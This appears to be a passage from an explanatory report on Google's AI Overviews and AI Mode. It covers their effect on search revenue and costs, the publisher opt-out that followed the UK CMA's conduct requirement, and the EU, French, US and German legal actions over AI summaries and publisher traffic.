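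Schindler defended AI Mode by saying that people would not otherwise have made most of its queries. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that he also said many of the queries come from people at an early stage of deciding what to buy. But extra queries can't reduce revenue, even if they earn little, so if AI Mode slowed revenue growth, some of its queries must have replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more.

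Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are additional and 40 replace an ordinary search. AI Mode then increases Google's revenue only if the average AI Mode query earns more than 40 percent of what the average replaced search would have earned. Google hasn't disclosed how much less AI Mode earns or the exact share of additional queries, so outsiders can't tell whether AI Mode raises or lowers its revenue.

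### What does this say about AI Overviews?

Alphabet's revenue figures don't separate pages with AI Overviews from pages without them. Search income grew up to mid-2026, so the summaries did not cause the quick collapse that some investors had feared. They may not have contributed to the growth, however, because Google credited much of it to retailers and financial companies, and was also improving its advertising tools and raising prices per click.

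The slowdown in autumn 2026 is equally hard to attribute to AI Overviews, because Google blamed AI Mode. AI Overviews may have contributed indirectly. Since May 2026, follow-up questions under a summary have led to AI Mode, where Google earns less, and the slowdown came in the first full quarter after that change. But Google has not said how many AI Mode queries start from a summary.

Google's most specific statement about revenue from AI Overviews came in 2025, when Schindler told investors that they made money at approximately the same rate as ordinary search. The field experiment's result for sponsored clicks is consistent with that. But "rate" could mean revenue per search or per page, and it matters whether Google compared similar searches. If it compared all pages that have summaries with all pages that don't, the claim would be surprising, because summaries appear more often when people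 ask questions, while advertisers prefer searches for products. Alphabet's statements in 2026 were vaguer. In February it said only that AI Overviews "continue to perform very well", and in April it said they were driving overall Search growth.

### What do the summaries cost to run?

Writing a summary takes more computing than listing links, so a page could earn the same as before and still make less profit. Google has released only percentages:

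- The cost of running Gemini models, per unit of work, fell 78 percent during 2025.
- The cost of "core AI responses" in AI Overviews and AI Mode fell by more than 30 percent between their upgrades to Gemini 3 and April 2026.
- In July 2026 Pichai said that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since the product's launch.

These are costs per response, and the total also depends on how many responses Google produces. A 43 percent increase in responses would offset a 30 percent cut in the cost of each one. AI Mode's queries were doubling every quarter in its first year, so its total cost could easily have risen while each answer got cheaper. Without a starting cost in dollars, these figures also can't show whether a summary costs a lot or a little compared with what an average search earns.

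Profits give some indirect evidence that the costs were manageable, at least until early 2026. The division that includes Search, YouTube and subscriptions kept 41.9 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the last quarter of 2025 and 45.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, but much of that pays for data centres that also serve its cloud customers.

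## What control do publishers have, and what have regulators and courts done?

Since 31 August 2026, website owners worldwide have been able to keep their sites out of AI Overviews without losing their ordinary Google listings. Google began testing this opt-out in June, the same day Britain's competition regulator made one compulsory. Opting out probably won't bring most publishers many extra readers, because Google can still answer the same question from other websites.

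### The choice publishers had before

A program called Googlebot collects web pages for Google's index, which Google uses for both ordinary results and AI summaries. A publisher could block Googlebot, but would then lose most of its visitors from Google.

Other instructions limited what Google could show from a page, but they applied to ordinary results too. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* gives the example of nosnippet, which keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the few lines under the page's ordinary link. A recipe website that used it would have kept its recipes out of the summary but made its link less inviting.

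A separate setting called Google-Extended controlled whether Google could use a site's pages to train future Gemini models, and whether the Gemini app and a service for business customers could use them for grounding. It had no effect on AI Overviews, so a publisher could refuse all of these uses and still see Google summarise its articles above the search results.

| Setting | Effect on AI Overviews | Effect on ordinary results |
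|---|---|---|
| nosnippet | Keeps the page's text out | Removes the snippet |
| max-snippet | Limits the text Google can show | Shortens the snippet |
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page |
| Google-Extended | None on whether the site appears | None |
| Search generative AI control (2026) | Removes the site | None, according to Google |

Google considered finer controls well before it offered one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* describes one option that would have let publishers stay out of Google's direct answers without losing their snippets or ranking, and another that would have let them refuse grounding alone. The list refers to Search Generative Experience, the feature's name until May 2024, so Google probably considered something close to the present opt-out at least two years before testing it.

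### The British requirement

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for how the company behaves. It proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. The binding text is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must:

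- let publishers withhold their content from the training and grounding of its AI, both in Search and in other products
- let them withhold it from grounding in Search by directory (a section of a website) and by individual page
- give them figures on how people engage with their content in AI features
- credit sources clearly and accurately, with an easy way to reach them
- not penalise anyone for opting out.

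Most of the rule came into force on 3 December 2026, and the page-level controls are due by 3 March 2027. It covers AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. It does not protect a British newspaper when someone searches from France.

In February, Google called a granular opt-out a substantial engineering challenge, according to PPC Land. It told the CMA that page-level controls would mean crawling pages repeatedly, at a cost to both Google and publishers, and would give users confusing and inconsistent results.

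The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, rejects most of this. The CMA had seen no evidence that page-level controls would require more crawling, and Google already offered page-level controls for other purposes. Google later agreed that the controls were feasible but said it needed nine months to build them, which the CMA allowed. The engineering argument therefore justified a delay, but not the lack of an opt-out. Google started testing the simpler version four months after calling the task a substantial challenge.

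The argument that opt-outs would make the summaries less useful is harder to dismiss. If the best medical websites opt out, Google will have to write its health summaries from worse ones. When the CMA considered this problem for the training controls, it accepted that withdrawals could affect quality but expected little harm, because Google has a huge index and can pay for content it needs. Nobody has yet measured what happens to the summaries when many good sources leave.

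Google also warned that strict rules on crediting sources could force it to show dozens of links, some irrelevant or unreliable. The CMA partly conceded, dropping a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer because it is technically difficult to identify them.

### What the CMA decided not to require

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and for AI. This would let them block the AI crawler themselves and see from their own server records what Google had collected for each purpose. Google called this an extreme structural remedy. Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine, also thought it was disproportionate.

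The CMA judged separate crawlers about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler of that size would cost Google a lot and put a small extra load on a huge number of websites. The regulator would also still have to check how Google used the pages, because Google could share them internally between the two crawlers. This weakens the case of publishers who prefer separate crawlers because they don't trust Google.

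The CMA also rejected a request for separate opt-outs from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said the two were becoming a single experience, and the regulator worried that too many settings would make the choice harder. A publisher that wants to be cited in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode therefore has to accept both or opt out of both.

Google doesn't have to publish accuracy rates for its summaries either. An early draft of the CMA's guidance included such figures, but the regulator removed them because competitors publish none for people to compare with Google's. Google must explain how it ensures and measures factuality but doesn't have to give the results, so anyone who wants an error rate will still need outside studies.

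### What the opt-out covers

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced on 3 June that the test would start with some British websites. Google published instructions in July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes a later note from Google that all websites worldwide had the control as of 31 August. Google has therefore gone further than the British rule requires, since the rule applies only to answers shown in the UK.

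The setting is in Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, excluding a site removes its links and text from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google Discover. Google also stops using the site to ground answers in those features. The change usually takes a day or two, though old copies can linger. Sites are included by default, even if their owners never open Search Console.

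An owner can apply the control to one section of a site, although people often describe it as site-wide. A newspaper could take out its recipes without removing its news. From March, the page-level version should let it withhold a single exclusive investigation.

The opt-out leaves several other uses of a site's content untouched:

- **Training.** Publishers have to use Google-Extended for this. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* extend that setting to the models behind AI Overviews, including fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Google doesn't have to remove anything it has already added to a model.
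- **Ordinary search.** Google can still use the pages to improve its understanding of language in queries and on websites.
- **Shopping and ads.** A retailer that sends product details to Google through Merchant Center has made a separate choice, which the opt-out does not override.
- **Copies.** Google may not knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but the CMA allows it to use open-source datasets that obtained the same content legally.

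Many publishers worried about the loophole for copies, pointing out that the legality of some open datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that these datasets are open to everyone, so they give Google no advantage. That answers the concern about competition, but a publisher that wants its text out of Google's AI may not care whether other companies have it too.

Other sites' rewrites of a publisher's stories are probably a bigger gap in the opt-out for news publishers. Google warns that content from other sites may appear similar to that of a site that has opted out. If a newspaper opts out and ten others report a story it broke, Google can still summarise their reports.

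### Does opting out hurt a site's ranking?

Google says it does not use the opt-out as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. In the UK, it is also illegal for Google to punish a site for opting out by ranking it lower or removing its snippets.

The protection is weaker against accidental effects. In its notes, the CMA prohibits ranking signals and display changes intended to disadvantage sites that opt out, but accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect. For example, Agarwal and Sen write that appearing in AI Overviews might gradually help a site's ordinary ranking. If so, a site that opted out would fall behind without Google intending it.

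There is no good evidence yet on whether this happens. A large publisher could test it by opting out a random selection of comparable sections and tracking their search positions for several months. Once the finer control arrives, it could run the same test on individual pages.

### The new click figures

On 1 December Google added clicks and click-through rates to its reports for website owners, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. The British requirement to supply engagement figures took effect two days later.

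Google says that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, publishing consultant Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a group of websites and found that this wasn't true of most of them. They appeared in AI features more often in the later of two periods, but most had lower click-through rates. Wilson-Beales notes that these sites are not a fair sample of the web.

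Even if Google is right, "half" means that the typical site does about equally well in both places. Search overall is also an easy comparison, because it includes links far down the page that hardly anyone clicks. Above all, a click-through rate doesn't measure how many people would have visited without the summary. Publishers need that number to judge their losses, and only experiments like Agarwal and Sen's come close to measuring it.

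The reports also combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, so a publisher can't tell which of them sent a visitor. Publishers asked the CMA to require separate figures, and Google objected that these would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA did not require them, but it expects Google to give publishers an easy way to recognise visits from AI features in their own records. Publishers could then test Google's claim that these visitors stay longer, though not for AI Overviews alone.

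### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, less than six months after the Independent Publishers Alliance complained. The case falls under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission is concerned that Google may be using its power in search to get publishers' content for its AI on unfair terms, and to give itself access that competing AI developers don't have.

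Google's opt-out is directly relevant to the first part, because publishers can now refuse without leaving Search. The Commission has therefore been asking them whether the opt-out is useful. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their answers were due by 28 August and might determine whether the opt-out is enough. The deadline was three days before Google finished making the opt-out available, so some publishers probably had to answer before they could try it. The Express Tribune carried the Reuters report on the same questions, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

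The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishers' associations submitted evidence from the first months of AI Overviews in France. A fine could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The French evidence could be unusually useful because Google launched the feature there on a single known date, long after it had launched in neighbouring countries. Researchers could compare French websites with German or Spanish ones before and after July 2026, much as others did with Wikipedia.

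The French newspapers' trade association, the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, also filed a complaint with France's competition authority on 11 August, twenty days after the launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that the association wants the authority to force Google to pay for the content in AI Overviews, and links the request to a July ruling against Meta. The British rule does not require Google to pay for this content.

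### Lawsuits in the United States and Germany

American publishers have relied more on private lawsuits. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in federal court on 12 September 2025 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Penske argues that publishers can't do without Google's search traffic, and that Google uses this to force them to supply material for AI answers that then replace visits to their sites. Chegg, an online education company, had sued on similar grounds that February.

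When Penske sued, Google called the claims meritless and said AI Overviews makes Search more helpful and sends visitors to a wider range of websites. PPC Land's chronology of AI Overviews, which runs to August 2026, lists the Penske complaint but no ruling on it.

The opt-out strengthens Google's response to the coercion argument from now on. It helps less for the period before August 2026, when an American publisher that wanted to stay out of the summaries had to accept a worse listing in ordinary results. Penske would still have to prove the other parts of an antitrust case. Agarwal and Sen say their experiment does not establish a violation, since it doesn't address matters such as how to define the market.

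On the separate question of copyright, Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* describes Google's position that training on public web pages should count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. That argument concerns training, so it does not directly settle whether Google may use a page to write a summary, and it is no defence to a claim of coercion. One factor in fair use is whether the new work harms the market for the original. Lost clicks could matter there, but a publisher would also have to show that the summary copied something copyright protects, and copyright does not protect facts alone.

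German courts have ruled on whether Google is liable for false summaries. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's case but accepted that Google could be liable in principle. In May 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction holding Google directly liable for a defamatory AI Overview, with penalties of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court reasoned that a company whose system writes new text is its author, whereas a search engine that lists links is only an intermediary. The decision makes serious errors more expensive for Google but doesn't give publishers any money or visitors.

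### Would an opt-out bring visitors back?

A publisher can opt out only for its own pages, so a summary written from other sites can still take clicks away from it. Suppose ten gardening websites explain how to get rid of weeds and one opts out. Google can write the summary from the other nine. The tenth site's ordinary link still appears below the summary, where fewer people click, and the site has also lost its chance of a link in the summary.

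Agarwal and Sen make this argument, but they go too far in concluding that a publisher is unlikely to receive any traffic when a summary appears, whether it opts in or out. People in their own experiment still made 0.38 organic clicks per search with a summary. They are right, though, that one site's departure would not restore the missing 0.23 clicks per search.

If most of the ten sites opted out together, Google might have too little good material and show no summary. But each site has a reason not to opt out first, because the sites that stay get the remaining links. Competition law may also make coordination risky for publishers. Opting out makes more sense for a site with something nobody else can supply, such as original test results or a large collection of restaurant reviews.

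The CMA hopes that the threat of leaving will give publishers more power to negotiate. Some publishers told the regulator that leaving would be too risky because AI Overviews are so prominent. Publishers would be in a stronger position if people also found them through other search engines, but KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued that the CMA's proposed rules would do little to help Google's search competitors. The CMA plans to monitor whether publishers get fair payment and has said it will bring forward further measures if needed.

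### Better links or payment?

More prominent links could send more people to websites while keeping the summaries. Google says it has added more links within the text, previews of websites, and labels for publications that a person subscribes to. These changes should help a little, but the gap is large. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries produced about 8 percent of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with a summary, the links attract about 0.03 clicks per search and would need to attract about 0.26, nearly nine times as many, to make up for the loss. If the 8 percent refers to clicks across all searches, they would need to attract more than three times as many.

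Moving summaries further down the page might help publishers more, since clicks were lost mostly where the summary came first. But people who want the answer would take longer to find it. None of the regulators has ordered this so far, and the CMA deliberately avoided prescribing a design.

Google could compensate publishers without changing the search results page. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* says there may be opportunities for commercial partnerships when AI services ground their answers in websites, and that the company already has agreements with several publishers for broad rights to data. These deals are voluntary, so Google chooses which publishers to pay.

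The obvious way to compensate publishers, a fee for each citation, would often send money to the wrong websites. When a summary appeared at the top of the page, more than half of the lost clicks would have gone to the first two organic results. In Xu and colleagues' sample, fewer than a third of the websites that summaries cited were among the top five links. A site could therefore lose readers to a summary that cites other sites, and receive nothing. The most cited website in that sample was YouTube, which Google owns.

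Licensing deals for a whole site avoid that problem, but Agarwal and Sen point out that a fee may replace some advertising income but not the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber or learn what readers want. It would also make publishers more dependent on Google. Large publishers can negotiate, while a travel blog has little to bargain with, so voluntary deals could leave the smallest sites worse off relative to larger ones.

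One response to the CMA's consultation proposed mandatory licensing, which could include small publishers. The response argued that Google's greater bargaining power had weakened Europe's earlier attempt to give publishers a right to refuse or charge. Somebody would have to set the price of a mandatory license, which is difficult because Google has not published how many visits each site has lost or how much it earns from the summaries.
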